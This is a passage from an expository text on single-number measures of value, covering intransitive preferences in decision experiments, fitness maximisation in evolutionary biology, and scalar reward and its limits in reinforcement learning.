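Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, calls this kind of rule a lexicographic semiorder. It is appealing when scores are unreliable. In his example, an employer treats two applicants as equally bright if their IQ scores are within 3 points and then hires the more experienced one. As with the cups of coffee, rounding first would avoid the circle. Quality bands of 0 to 5 and 6 to 10 give the order Z, X, Y, but the 4-point gap between Y and Z then counts and the equal gap between X and Y doesn't.

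The threshold rule ignores some of the information, but circles can also arise when a chooser uses all of it. A chooser can give each option a total and compare the totals, or compare the options measure by measure and add up the advantages. Tversky thinks the second method is often easier, because comparing two people's intelligence is simpler than combining one person's intelligence and emotional stability. He proved that, with three or more measures, the second method is guaranteed to be transitive only if every advantage counts in strict proportion to its size. In that case it gives the same result as comparing totals.

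The three universities show what goes wrong otherwise. Suppose a 2-point lead counts four times as much as a 1-point lead. A leads B by 1 on research and 1 on outside impact but trails by 2 on teaching, so B wins by 4 to 2. In the same way, C beats B and A beats C. These results form a circle in the opposite direction to the majority circle.

### Tversky's gamblers and the critics

Tversky tested the threshold rule with five gambles. The first offered a 7/24 chance of $5.00. Each later gamble raised the chance by another 1/24 and cut the prize by another 25 cents, down to an 11/24 chance of $4.00. Participants saw the prize as a number but the chance only as a sector of a disc, which made neighbouring chances hard to tell apart. After a first session with 18 Harvard undergraduates, Tversky kept the eight who mostly chose the bigger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles and the better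 chance when comparing the first and last. Over the next five weeks, each chose between every pair 20 times.

For six of the eight participants, the majority choices were intransitive, always in the direction Tversky had predicted. When choosing between adjacent gambles, one participant picked the one with the bigger prize 75% to 85% of the time, but picked the $5.00 gamble over the $4.00 gamble only 15% of the time. When Tversky explained transitivity to the participants, they were almost certain their own preferences were transitive.

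As with the person whose mood changes from day to day, circular majorities don't prove circular preferences. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences*, therefore used a different test. Someone who has a transitive ranking at every moment, even a changing one, must satisfy

P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1

because whenever they rank x above y and y above z, they also rank x above z. The participant with the 15% figure took the $5.00 gamble over the middle one 70% of the time and the middle one over the $4.00 gamble 60% of the time. They should therefore have taken the $5.00 gamble over the $4.00 one at least 30% of the time, or 6 times in 20 instead of 3. Taking all of this participant's choices together, Regenwetter and colleagues calculate that deviations this large would arise by chance about a third of the time.

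Tversky selected his eight participants because they seemed prone to circular preferences, but only one violated the test significantly. Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, using modern prizes and two additional sets of gambles. Again only one person violated the test significantly, in two of the three sets.

This supports transitivity at each moment, but not a fixed utility number for each gamble, because the model allows the ranking to change between any two choices. Participants also had to pick one gamble every time, so the experiment couldn't reveal pairs of gambles they couldn't rank.

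Alós-Ferrer and colleagues argue that some circles reflect real preferences. People usually take longer over close decisions and are less reliable in them, so if circles came from noise, at least some of the choices in them should be slow. As a first check, they looked at cases in two existing datasets where a participant's majority choices were intransitive. Every choice was faster than that participant's median in 54% of these cases in one dataset and 90% in the other. Their full method uses response times and choice frequencies to identify preferences without assuming a particular model of noise, and it also finds substantial numbers of circles. It does rely on people choosing faster when their preference is stronger.

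In a typical circle, people repeatedly gave up a little money for a slightly better chance of winning, then accepted a much worse chance for a much bigger prize. A threshold rule would produce this pattern if people ignored small differences in the prize, whereas Tversky's participants ignored small differences in the chance. But the rule doesn't seem to be common. Birnbaum (2010) tested for lexicographic semiorders in risky choices and found few people whose choices fitted any of them.

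People can also rank one set of options transitively and still rank a related set in a different order. In *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* (2025), 69 of 76 participants made no circular choices when comparing ways to divide a budget into three shares. Only 26 kept the same order across three transformed versions of the options.

### Scoring people's budgets

Economists have used the revealed-preference test to measure consistency in much larger groups. In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) studied who is more consistent and whether consistency is related to wealth. In their experiment, 1,182 Dutch adults each made 25 choices online. For each choice, they divided a budget between two accounts with different prices, knowing that a random draw would pay out one of the two with equal probability.

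The average score on Afriat's index was 0.881, so budgets had to shrink by about 12% on average to remove a person's contradictions. In a 2010 version of the paper, Choi and colleagues report that 45% of participants scored above 0.95 and 23% had no violations. Simulated participants who chose at random averaged 0.659. Most people's choices were therefore far from random, although most people violated GARP at least once.

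Younger, richer and better-educated participants tended to score higher for consistency. A score one standard deviation higher went with 15–19% more household wealth, and the link changed little when the researchers controlled for income, education and other factors. This correlation doesn't show that consistency made anyone richer.

A perfect score doesn't show that someone chose well. A participant who always put everything into the first account, even when it was the more expensive one, would be perfectly consistent. Since both accounts were equally likely to pay, there was no good reason to favour either. To detect such favouritism, Choi and colleagues added the mirror image of each choice, with the accounts and their prices swapped, and scored the combined data. The average score fell to 0.733. The failing example works the same way. The shopper buys more of the more expensive good by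 choosing (4, 2) at prices (2, 1), and the second purchase is the mirror image of the first.

Using only two goods also limits how well the experiment can test transitivity. With two goods, any violation of GARP includes two purchases that directly contradict each other, so the experiment can't identify people whose choices are consistent in every pair of purchases but form a cycle across three or more.

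Consistency may not be a general trait either. Chen and colleagues gave 22 similar choices to 1,055 customers of a Chinese supermarket chain and compared the results with two years of their meat and vegetable purchases. The average consistency scores were almost the same, 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the shop, but a person's score in one was unrelated to their score in the other.

The supermarket score is also less impressive than it looks. The researchers shuffled each person's spending shares across their budgets many times and checked whether the real choices scored higher than at least 95% of the shuffled ones. In the experiment, 77% of people passed this test, but only 23% of the same people passed it in the supermarket, so most people's supermarket choices were hard to distinguish from shuffled ones.

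More detailed data can produce a much lower estimate of consistency. *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (Crawford and Pless, 2026) analyses a year of purchases by 1,664 Danish households, recorded by day and barcode rather than totalled by month and broad category. It estimates that poor decisions cost households, on average, almost half of their day-to-day consumption budgets.

Some of this may not be waste. A household that stocks up on coffee on Monday has less use for coffee on Tuesday, but a test that applies one fixed utility function to every day's basket can count that change as a contradiction. Crawford and Pless reply that violations caused only by the data wouldn't vary systematically with people's feelings. Households that reported stress or worry about money chose more consistently than others in similar circumstances. This suggests the scores reflect a real difference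 between households, though it could be how steadily they shop as much as how well they follow their preferences.

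## Why does evolutionary biology use one fitness number?

Types of organism compete by leaving descendants, so a trait affects the competition only through how many descendants its bearer leaves. Biologists can, in principle, count those descendants, whereas economists have to infer a household's utility numbers from what it buys.

### Survival, fertility and mating in one unit

Suppose a population has two types of bird, each of which breeds once. A cautious fledgling has an 80% chance of surviving to breed and then raises 2.5 fledglings on average. A bold fledgling has a 50% chance and then raises 5 on average. Multiplying gives an average of 2 descendants for each cautious fledgling and 2.5 for each bold one, so the bold type spreads. The two measures multiply because a bird must survive before it can breed, so nobody has to decide how much one is worth in terms of the other, as the hiring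 committee did with teaching and research.

Mating success can also be measured in offspring, so a long tail that shortens a peacock's life can still raise his fitness if it brings him enough extra matings. For organisms that are both male and female, *When do optimisation arguments make evolutionary sense?* (Gyllenberg, Metz and Service, 2011) counts half the total offspring an individual mothers and fathers. A plant that sets 10 seeds and fathers 6 on other plants has a fitness of 8.

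If wᵢ is the number of descendants that each member of type i leaves in the next generation, the type's share of the population changes by this rule:

new share of type i = old share × wᵢ / w̄

Here w̄ is the average of w over the whole population. If half the birds are bold, the average is 2.25, and the bold share rises to 0.5 × 2.5 / 2.25, or about 56%. It reaches 61% a generation later and 90% after ten generations.

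These numbers carry more information than an ordinal ranking. Raising w from 2.5 to 4 for the bold birds alone would not change the ranking, but the bold birds would take over faster. Doubling w for both types would not affect either type's share of the population.

### Several numbers called fitness

If two types breed at different ages, different ways of counting descendants can rank them differently. Suppose an early breeder has 2 offspring at age 1 and then dies, and a late breeder has 3 offspring at age 2 and then dies. The late breeder ranks higher by lifetime number of offspring, R₀, which is 3 for the late breeder and 2 for the early one. The early breeder ranks higher by rate of exponential growth, r, which in this simple case is ln R₀ divided by the age at breeding. That gives ln 2 = 0.69 for the early breeder and (ln 3)/2 = 0.55 for the late one. After ten years, one early breeder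 has 1,024 living descendants and one late breeder has 243.

No population can grow like that for long, and which type wins in a crowded population depends on how crowding does its damage:

- Suppose crowding adds the same risk of death at every age. Early breeders stop increasing when half of them survive each year, since 2 × 1/2 = 1. A late breeder has to survive two such years, so it leaves 3 × 1/4 = 0.75 offspring and its line dies out.
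- Suppose crowding kills only newborns. Early breeders again stop increasing when half survive, but a late breeder now leaves 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 offspring, and its type takes over.

The type with the higher r wins in the first case, and the type with the higher R₀ wins in the second. Metz, Mylius and Diekmann (1996), in *When Does Evolution Optimize?*, show how much this can change predictions. In their example, an organism that matures at age T produces offspring at a rate of T − 1 a year from then on, so maturing later makes it more fertile but less likely to survive to adulthood. Suppose that, without crowding, juveniles die at a rate of 0.25 a year and adults at 0.45. If crowding cuts everyone's birth rate by the same proportion, the organism should evolve to mature at age 5. If crowding raises all death rates equally, it should mature at about 3.5, and if crowding raises only the juvenile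 death rate, at about 3.

When conditions fluctuate, two more measures, the arithmetic and geometric mean growth factors, can rank types differently. Suppose one type's yearly growth factor alternates between 2 and 0.5, while a rival's is always 1.1. The first type has the higher arithmetic mean, 1.25. But growth factors multiply over time, and 2 × 0.5 = 1, so after ten years the first type is back to its original number, while the rival has grown to 2.6 times its own. The geometric mean, which is 1 for the first type and 1.1 for the rival, predicts which type grows more.

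Metz and colleagues propose a single definition of fitness that covers all these cases. It is the long-run average rate, written ρ (the Greek letter rho), at which a type would grow in a given environment if it were too rare to affect that environment. In a constant environment, ρ equals r. R₀ is above 1 exactly when r is above 0, so R₀ also shows whether a rare type will increase, but not how fast.

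### When is there a lasting ranking of types?

Under this definition, fitness depends on the type's strategy X and the environment E, so Metz and colleagues write it as ρ(X, E). The environment is everything outside the individual that affects its survival and reproduction, including other members of its species. An established type's population neither grows nor shrinks in the long run, so its fitness is zero in the environment it has produced. A new type can invade if its fitness in that environment is above zero.

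One of their examples concerns birds that compete for nest sites. Each spring the surviving birds get sites at random, and those without one disappear. Suppose there are 100 sites, each nesting bird raises 3 young, and half of all birds survive the winter. The population settles at 200 birds each spring, half of which get a site. A new type that raises 4 young, making 5 birds with the parent, then grows by a factor of 0.5 × 5 × 0.5 = 1.25 a year. As it takes over, the population rises to 250, only 40% of birds get a site, and the new type's growth factor falls to 1. The old type's growth factor would then be 0.8, so it can't come back.

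Some biologists say that evolution maximises R₀ and that R₀ always equals 1 in a stable population. These claims are consistent because R₀ depends on the environment as well as the type of bird. Each new type has a higher R₀ than the last in any given environment, but the environment gets worse until the new type only just replaces itself, which means its R₀ is 1.

For these birds a fixed quantity, the number of young, decides every contest. Metz and colleagues prove when such a quantity exists. Evolution maximises some fixed function ψ (psi) of the strategy, whatever strategies happen to be available, exactly when there is also a function φ (phi) of the environment such that

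sign of ρ(X, E) = sign of (ψ(X) + φ(E))

The function ψ measures how well a type copes, and φ measures how good the environment is for organisms of this kind. A type increases when ψ + φ is positive. For the birds, ψ is the logarithm of 1 plus the number of young, and φ is the logarithm of the product of the winter survival rate and the number of sites per bird. Before the new type arrives, ψ is ln 4 and φ is ln 0.25, so their sum is zero.

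To prove this, suppose the condition holds. An established type then has ψ + φ = 0, so φ of its environment is −ψ, and a new type can invade if and only if its ψ is higher than the established type's. Conversely, if some number ψ predicts the winner between any two types, we can define φ of each type's environment as −ψ of that type, and the condition holds. It also follows that evolution minimises φ, so the type that survives is the one that can just cope with the worst environment.

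The condition concerns only the sign of fitness, so the ranking by growth rate can change with the environment while the ranking by ψ stays fixed. In another of their models, a type's yearly growth factor is a × fᵇ, where f falls from 1 in an empty habitat towards 0 in a crowded one. If the first type has a = 10 and b = 2, and the second has a = 4 and b = 1, then in an empty habitat the first grows tenfold and the second fourfold. But once the first type has filled the habitat, f is about 0.32, and the second type can invade with a growth factor of about 1.26. When the second type has taken over, f is 0.25 and the first type's growth factor is 0.63, so it can't invade. Evolution maximises ln(a)/b, which is 1.15 for the first type and 1.39 for the second.

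Gyllenberg and colleagues point out that ψ is an order-preserving number, like the numbers that represent a preference ranking, and that the mathematics goes back to the same work by Cantor. ψ represents the relation "can invade, or at least hold its own against". They report that, under mild continuity assumptions, such a number can fail to exist only if there are two types and neither can invade the other, which corresponds to a failure of completeness, or if the relation runs in a circle. Two types that can each invade the other count as a degenerate circle.

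### Why populations usually break the condition

The condition requires every effect that a population has on its surroundings to reduce to one quantity, and every type to benefit from more of it. Suppose one type of bird eats seeds and another eats insects. Each type leaves plenty of the other's food, so either can invade a population of the other. If one number decided every contest, each type's number would have to be higher than the other's, which is impossible.

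Small changes to a model can change what evolution maximises, or whether it maximises anything. Epidemiologists long treated it as close to dogma that a disease evolves to maximise R₀, the number of new infections that one case causes in an otherwise uninfected population. Gyllenberg and colleagues compare several models of a disease whose strains differ in how fast they spread and how quickly they kill. In the simplest, the number of uninfected hosts is the only feature of the environment that affects a strain's success. The strain that can persist with the fewest uninfected hosts wins, and it also has the highest R₀. If crowding among uninfected hosts also raises every host's death rate, evolution still maximises a fixed quantity, but that quantity is no longer R₀. If infected hosts add to the crowding too, two separate features of the environment affect a strain's success, and there is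 no fixed quantity that evolution maximises.

Metz, Mylius and Diekmann (2008) conclude in *When does evolution optimize?*, the published version of the theorem, that pure optimisation works only when the feedback between a population and its environment is "of a particularly simple kind". Gyllenberg and colleagues suspect that optimisation models are common in textbooks because authors simplify to make the mathematics easier. These are judgements about models, so evidence from real organisms is needed to show how often optimisation applies in natural populations.

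### Lizards

Side-blotched lizards are the best-known case. Males have one of three throat colours, each with a different way of getting mates. Orange males are aggressive and hold large territories with many females. Yellow males look like females and sneak into those territories to mate. Blue males guard their mates and cooperate with their neighbours, which works against yellow males but fails against orange ones. Sinervo and Lively (1996) applied a game-theory model to field data on the three colours in *The rock–paper–scissors game and the evolution of alternative male strategies*. Yellow beats orange, blue beats yellow and orange beats blue, forming a circle like those majority voting can produce.

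Friedman, Magnani and colleagues (2017), in *Evolutionary games, climate and the generation of diversity*, tested this with a broader measure of fitness, the number of male offspring that survive to adulthood. They used yearly counts from 1990 to 2013 at a site near Los Banos, California. In a 1999 experiment, the team also stocked three other rocky outcrops with laboratory-bred young, making a different colour gene the most common on each. On the "orange" outcrop, for example, the shares were 52% orange, 32% yellow and 16% blue. They fitted the update rule for shares to all four populations, letting each colour's fitness depend on how common the others were.

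| Most common colour | Fittest | Second | Least fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | yellow | blue | orange |
| Yellow | blue | orange | yellow |
| Blue | orange | yellow | blue |

The colour that does best against each common colour still follows a rock-paper-scissors cycle. Earlier estimates, which counted only the offspring each male sired, ranked the common colour second of the three. In the newer estimates it ranks last, so each colour can invade a population of either of the others. This rules out a lasting ranking just as firmly, but the cause is as much the advantage of being rare, as with the seed-eaters and insect-eaters, as it is the cycle.

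With average weather and population density, the fitted model settles at 38% orange, 40% blue and 22% yellow, where all three colours are equally fit. Hot summers and changes in density keep moving this balance point, and the model reproduces the four-to-five-year cycles seen in the field. The calculation assumes that three versions of one gene determine colour. This was the standard assumption until Corl, Guzman and colleagues identified the genetic basis of colour in *The genetics, evolution, and maintenance of a biological rock-paper-scissors game* (2026).

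### Bacteria

The philosopher Jonathan Birch's *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness* (2015) cites another circle, which Benjamin Kerr and colleagues described in 2002 in the gut bacterium *E. coli*. One strain makes a toxin that kills a sensitive strain. A resistant strain outgrows the toxin-maker because making toxin slows growth, and the sensitive strain outgrows the resistant one because resistance also slows growth. All three can persist if the bacteria spread only locally.

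Fitness differences between ordinary laboratory *E. coli* strains aren't fixed either. In *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous*, Ascensao, Abedi and colleagues (2025) used existing strains, each carrying one or two of five beneficial mutations from a long-running evolution experiment. They competed them in pairs, starting each strain at about 1%, 20%, 80% or 99% of the mixture. In about 80% of pairs, a strain's advantage depended on how common it was, and that advantage usually shrank as the strain spread.

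Part of the explanation is that a fast-growing strain uses up the sugar sooner when it is common, which leaves less time for its advantage to build up. Suppose a mutant grows 10% faster than its ancestor, and whichever strain is common multiplies a hundredfold before the sugar runs out. The natural log of the mutant-to-ancestor ratio rises by 0.46 per cycle when the mutant is rare, but by only 0.42 when it is common.

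This mechanism changes the size of an advantage but can't reverse it, so the order of the strains stays the same. The researchers also report violations of transitivity, but they use the word more strictly than economists do, to mean that the measured difference between two strains doesn't match the difference calculated from each strain's advantage over a third. The sizes of the advantages can fail to add up in this way even when no strains beat one another in a circle. In at least two pairs, however, each strain had the advantage when it was rare, so no fixed order could describe them.

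### Yeast

In most of these cases the rivals live side by side. Buskirk, Rokes and Lang (2020), in *Adaptive evolution of nontransitive fitness in yeast*, instead asked whether a population can evolve into one that loses to its own ancestor. They revived frozen yeast from three points in a 1,000-generation experiment. Yeast from generation 335 was 3.8% fitter than the ancestor, and yeast from generation 1,000 was 1.2% fitter than yeast from generation 335. If these advantages added up, the final yeast would have beaten the ancestor by about 5%, but it often lost.

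The cause was a virus that lives inside yeast cells. It makes a toxin that kills other yeast, and it makes its host immune to that toxin. By generation 335 this population's virus had stopped making the toxin, and by generation 1,000 it no longer gave immunity, so the ancestor could poison its descendants. When the researchers removed the virus from the ancestor, the final yeast beat the ancestor by 4.3%.

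The virus seems to have deteriorated because defective viruses outcompete normal ones inside the cell. They have no measurable effect on the cell's growth unless it is exposed to toxin. When the researchers put normal and defective viruses into the same cells, every line of yeast lost its ability to kill. Selection was therefore acting on the yeast and the viruses at the same time. Among 142 populations from the same experiment, about half lost some or all of their killing ability, and about a tenth lost both killing and immunity. The full sequence, in which a descendant loses to its ancestor, comes from one population.

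Paquin and Adams had earlier reported the same phenomenon in yeast, but they were probably mistaken. They described four successive takeovers in 245 generations, but Buskirk and colleagues calculate that even the strongest known mutation in those conditions would need at least 150 generations to take over. Buskirk's group thinks the earlier study compared lineages that were alive at the same time.

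In their commentary *Failure to progress*, Greig and Ono (2021) take the experiment to confirm that natural selection can sometimes reduce fitness. That depends on the environment in which we measure fitness. Each new type was fitter, in the conditions of its time, than the one it replaced. The final yeast does worse than the ancestor only when the toxin is back, and even then it wins if it starts out common enough. Neither can invade the other when rare, which corresponds to incompleteness in a ranking.

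### Do organisms behave as if they were maximising fitness?

Ecologists often model animals as if they were trying to maximise their fitness, much as economists model shoppers as maximising utility. Birch reports that most population geneticists doubt whether theory can justify this approach. He separates claims about a population's average fitness from claims about individuals. He also separates claims about where evolution stops from claims about which way it moves.

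Average fitness can fall even when only selection is acting. Suppose cooperators each leave 3 − 2x offspring and cheats each leave 3.5 − 2x, where x is the share of cheats. Cheats always leave 0.5 more offspring than cooperators, so they take over. But everyone leaves fewer offspring as cheats spread, so average fitness falls from 3 to 1.5.

In 1930 the statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher published a "fundamental theorem of natural selection" that equates the rate of increase in average fitness with a variance. Because a variance can't be negative, the theorem seems to rule out a fall in average fitness. On the modern reading, which George Price proposed in 1972, it covers only the change that would occur if each gene's average effect on fitness stayed the same. When half the population cheats, average fitness is 2.25. One generation later, the extra cheats would have raised the average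 by 0.03 if fitnesses had stayed fixed, but it actually falls by 0.08.

Samir Okasha, another philosopher of biology, has suggested that this partial change is the effect of selection in a constant environment, if a gene's environment includes the other genes around it. Birch replies that selection changes the mix of genes and therefore the environment. In the difficult cases selection never acts in a constant environment, and the principle implies only that average fitness rises when the difficulties are absent.

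The biologist Alan Grafen instead defends a claim about individuals. His Formal Darwinism project connects an equation for changes in gene frequencies with the mathematics of optimal choice. Its main results say, roughly, that every individual has the fittest available form if and only if there are no fitness differences for selection to act on and no available alternative would spread if it appeared. The proofs assume that there is no mutation, that inheritance is fair, that all individuals face the same problem, and that fitness doesn't depend on how common each type is. Grafen's first version also excluded social behaviour. He later included it by using inclusive fitness instead of counting only an individual's own offspring. Inclusive fitness also counts the individual's effects on relatives, weighted by relatedness.

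Birch accepts the proofs but argues that they don't show where evolution stops. Sickle-cell anaemia is one of his examples. People with one copy of the sickle-cell variant resist malaria, and people with two become seriously ill. Suppose the fitnesses are 0.8 with no copies, 1 with one and 0 with two. The variant then settles at one-sixth of all copies of the gene, and at that stable point only 28% of people have the fittest combination, one copy. If everyone had one copy, the whole population would have the fittest combination, but it wouldn't stay that way, because half of the next generation would have either none or two.

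Grafen's results also don't show whether evolution approaches an optimum, since they hold equally well for populations that keep cycling. Grafen acknowledges the awkward cases but still sees "a very general expectation of something close to fitness maximization". Birch thinks this overstates the results. Okasha and Cédric Paternotte see another use for the results, as a test that any good definition of individual fitness should pass and that inclusive fitness does pass. This use is compatible with Birch's critique, because a definition of fitness can be good even if evolution doesn't maximise fitness so defined.

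The assumption that fitness doesn't depend on how common each type is seems especially restrictive, because it fails in most pairs of *E. coli* strains that Ascensao and colleagues tested. Andy Gardner and John Welch have suggested treating the current mix of types as part of the environment that all the types share, as Metz and colleagues do. Each type then has a definite fitness, but the fittest type now may not be the fittest a generation later. Birch recommends looking for the specific conditions under which selection produces the fittest forms. If a trait is close to optimal, biologists can then ask whether those conditions held while it evolved.

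Optimisation models still often predict traits well, and Gyllenberg and colleagues explain why. A type that no rival can invade has the highest fitness in the environment it has produced, so a researcher who measures that environment can work out which strategy should be there. John and colleagues can list fitness among the scalars behind natural selection in the sense that every type can have one number at each moment and in each environment, but those numbers don't have to form a lasting ranking of types. To predict how fish will evolve under a new fishing regime, a researcher also has to predict the environment the fish will create, and today's fitness numbers don't contain that information.

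## Why does reinforcement learning use one reward number?

A population's surroundings determine how many descendants each type leaves, but in reinforcement learning an engineer chooses the reward. The engineer could give the program several numbers for each action, such as separate scores for speed, safety and energy use. Most engineers use a single number, partly because the usual learning rules require one.

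### Where the learning rule needs a single number

Suppose a hospital is training a delivery robot. At each step the robot is in some state, such as a place in the building, and takes an action, such as turning left. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The robot receives a reward r after each action, and its return G is the total of these rewards, with later ones counting for less:

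G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) is between 0 and 1. If it is 0.9, a reward of 1 on every step gives a return of 10, and a single reward of 10 after five steps adds about 5.9 to the return. The value of a policy is its average return over all possible chance outcomes. Since each policy has one value, the values give a complete ranking of policies.

Many training methods improve a policy by small policy-gradient steps:

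change in θ = step size × G × d

θ (theta) is an adjustable number inside the policy, and d is the direction that makes the action taken more likely. Suppose the robot takes a shortcut half the time, and a higher θ makes the shortcut more likely. With the standard formula for a choice between two actions, d is +0.5 after the shortcut and −0.5 after the long way round. If the shortcut brings a return of 4, θ rises by 2 times the step size. If it brings −3, θ falls by 1.5 times the step size. Averaged over many trips, these steps move θ in the direction that raises the policy's value.

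Now suppose the shortcut gives two returns, 4 for speed and −3 for safety. The speed return would raise θ by 2 and the safety return would lower it by 1.5. The formula doesn't determine whether θ should rise or fall, but a weighted sum of the returns does. If both weights are 1, the combined return is 1 and θ rises. If the safety weight is 2 instead, the combined return is −2 and θ falls.

Real policies have many adjustable numbers, so some changes to them may improve every objective at once. A learner can make those changes without weighting the objectives, just as the hiring committee could use Pareto dominance to rank Brandt above Cole. Once every gain in speed reduces safety, the learner needs a rule for trading one against the other.

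The rule for comparing actions with several rewards doesn't have to be a weighted sum. Some methods estimate each action's return and pick the best action, which requires only a ranking. Researchers have built versions of these methods that compare lists of returns lexicographically. A policy-gradient step needs more than a ranking because it multiplies by the size of the return.

### The reward hypothesis

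Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis in 2004. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a scalar (single-number) signal that the agent receives. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023), Bowling, Martin and colleagues worked out the conditions under which this is true.

A goal can be treated as a ranking of histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and of lotteries over histories. If the ranking satisfies the four axioms of expected utility, each history h has a utility u(h), and better lotteries have higher average utility. The reward hypothesis then holds almost trivially, because the reward for each step can be the amount by which that step raises the utility of the history so far, and these rewards add up to the utility of the whole history.

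The trouble is that computing such a reward may require remembering everything that has happened. Engineers normally use a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state and action. To guarantee one, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, about time. Write t·A for history A with an extra step t at the beginning. The axiom requires that adding t to two histories multiplies the strength of preference between them by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1:

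u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × (u(A) − u(B))

They state it as indifference between two lotteries, so that it is a condition on the ranking itself and doesn't presuppose the numbers. To see why it is enough, let B be the empty history, with a utility of 0. The equation becomes:

u(t·A) = u(t) + γ(t) × u(A)

The utility of a history is therefore a reward for its first step, u(t), plus the discounted utility of the rest. Applying this to each step in turn gives a discounted return. Bowling and colleagues prove that a ranking has this form exactly when it satisfies all five axioms. Their discount can vary from step to step, unlike the usual constant γ.

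Each axiom excludes some goals:

- **Completeness** excludes goals that leave some histories unranked, as Patricia's preferences did with her two careers.
- **Transitivity** excludes goals that rank histories in a circle.
- **Independence** excludes many goals that set a limit on an average.
- **Continuity** excludes goals that give one thing absolute priority over another.
- **The time axiom** excludes goals in which an early step reverses the order of two continuations.

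Engineers often set limits on averages. In an example adapted from the paper, a fast taxi trip scores 1 for speed and −1 for safety, and a slow trip scores 0 for speed and 1 for safety. The goal is to get the highest average speed score while keeping the average safety score at 0 or above.

| Plan | Average speed | Average safety | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| P: fast or slow, on a coin toss | 0.5 | 0 | yes |
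| Q: always fast | 1 | −1 | no |
| Even chance of P or a slow trip | 0.25 | 0.5 | yes |
| Even chance of Q or a slow trip | 0.5 | 0 | yes |

P is better than Q because Q breaks the limit. But if we mix each of them equally with a slow trip, both mixtures are within the limit, and the mixture with Q is better because it is faster. Independence rules out this reversal.

The limit can violate continuity too. Suppose a third kind of trip scores 0 for speed and −1 for safety. Mixing even the smallest chance of that trip into P breaks the limit, so no mixture is exactly as good as an allowed plan with an average speed score of 0.

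Bowling and colleagues find such a goal hard to defend because it makes the right action depend on alternatives that never happened. Under plan P, a fast trip is acceptable only because the taxi would have gone slowly if the coin had landed the other way. Their objection seems weaker when the average covers a whole fleet, because the slow trips that offset the fast ones then actually happen.

### A goal that no Markov reward can express

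Suppose the hospital robot makes repeated trips, and a coin toss decides whether each trip uses the north or south corridor. The robot can keep left or right. Staff don't mind which side it uses, as long as it uses the same side in both corridors.

With a discount factor of 0.9, the trips count for a total of 10, so on average each corridor counts for 5, whatever the robot does. Let n(L) be the reward for keeping left in the north corridor, s(R) the reward for keeping right in the south corridor, and so on. The four policies that always use the same side in a given corridor have these values:

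| North | South | Acceptable? | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | left | yes | 5n(L) + 5s(L) |
| right | right | yes | 5n(R) + 5s(R) |
| left | right | no | 5n(L) + 5s(R) |
| right | left | no | 5n(R) + 5s(L) |

The values of the two acceptable policies add up to 5n(L) + 5s(L) + 5n(R) + 5s(R), and so do the values of the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable policies were strictly better than both unacceptable ones, the acceptable pair would have a higher total. So no choice of the four rewards can express what the staff want.

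An engineer can still make one acceptable policy the best. Rewarding the robot with 1 for keeping left gives "always left" a value of 10, each mixed policy 5 and "always right" 0. "Always right" then has the lowest score, even though it is also what the staff want.

The staff's ranking is complete and transitive, and a scalar can represent it, with 1 for each acceptable policy and 0 for the others. But that number can't be built from separate rewards for each state and action, because the ranking violates the time axiom. Under the axiom, an early step can weaken a preference between continuations but can't reverse it. In the staff's ranking, keeping left in the north makes left better than right in the south, and keeping right in the north makes right better.

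The proof follows Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021). *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* uses the reverse of this case, in which the acceptable policies take a different action in each of two states. It also mentions a more natural example, an agent on a grid that may go in any direction as long as it always goes the same way. DeepMind (2021), where most of the team worked, illustrated the result with a robot that must go all the way round a grid, either clockwise or anticlockwise.

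Abel and colleagues devised an efficient algorithm that determines whether a suitable Markov reward exists and, if so, finds one. To see how common goals without a suitable reward are, they applied it to randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets probably aren't typical of what engineers want, but the failures aren't limited to one contrived case.

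The algorithm also needs to know the environment. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that is suitable in both.

### Adding memory

The engineer can solve the corridor problem by including in the robot's state the side it used on its previous trip, then giving a reward of 1 whenever it uses the same side again. Both acceptable policies earn 1 on every trip after the first, so each has a value of 9. A policy that keeps left in one corridor and right in the other earns the reward only when the coin picks the same corridor twice in a row, so its value is 4.5.

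The reward is still a single number and is Markov with respect to the new states. Engineers sometimes write such rewards as a reward machine, a small table of memory states with rules for moving between them and a reward for each move.

Memory makes learning harder because it multiplies the number of states. Two corridors give six states if the robot also remembers the previous side, which can be left, right or none yet. If the robot had to remember the corridor and side of each of its last ten trips, there would be over a million possible memories.

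Someone also has to know what the robot should remember. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) gives the example of an agent that earns a reward for bringing coffee only if someone has asked for it and hasn't had it yet. An engineer who knows this rule can add "unserved request" to the state. An agent that doesn't know the rule will see the same delivery earn a reward on one occasion and nothing on another. The paper describes algorithms that let an agent learn what to remember, in the form of a small machine that it updates after each step.

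### Scoring several objectives under chance

Suppose the robot has one parcel, and the East and West wards both want it. Delivering it to East scores (1, 0) and delivering it to West scores (0, 1). The hospital cares about whichever ward does worse, so it scores the result by the smaller of the two numbers. If the robot chooses by tossing a coin, there are two ways to work out its score:

- Average first. Each ward gets 0.5 parcels on average, and the minimum of 0.5 and 0.5 is 0.5.
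- Take the minimum first. It is 0 wherever the parcel goes, so the average of the minimums is 0.

Researchers call the score of the averages "outer" scoring, or scalarised expected returns. They call the average of the scores "inner" scoring, or expected scalarised returns. A weighted sum gives the same answer whether the averaging or the scoring comes first, so the distinction matters only for other scoring rules.

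Outer scoring makes sense if the robot delivers a parcel every morning and the wards care about their supplies over the year. Inner scoring makes more sense if there will be only one parcel and the hospital cares who actually receives it.

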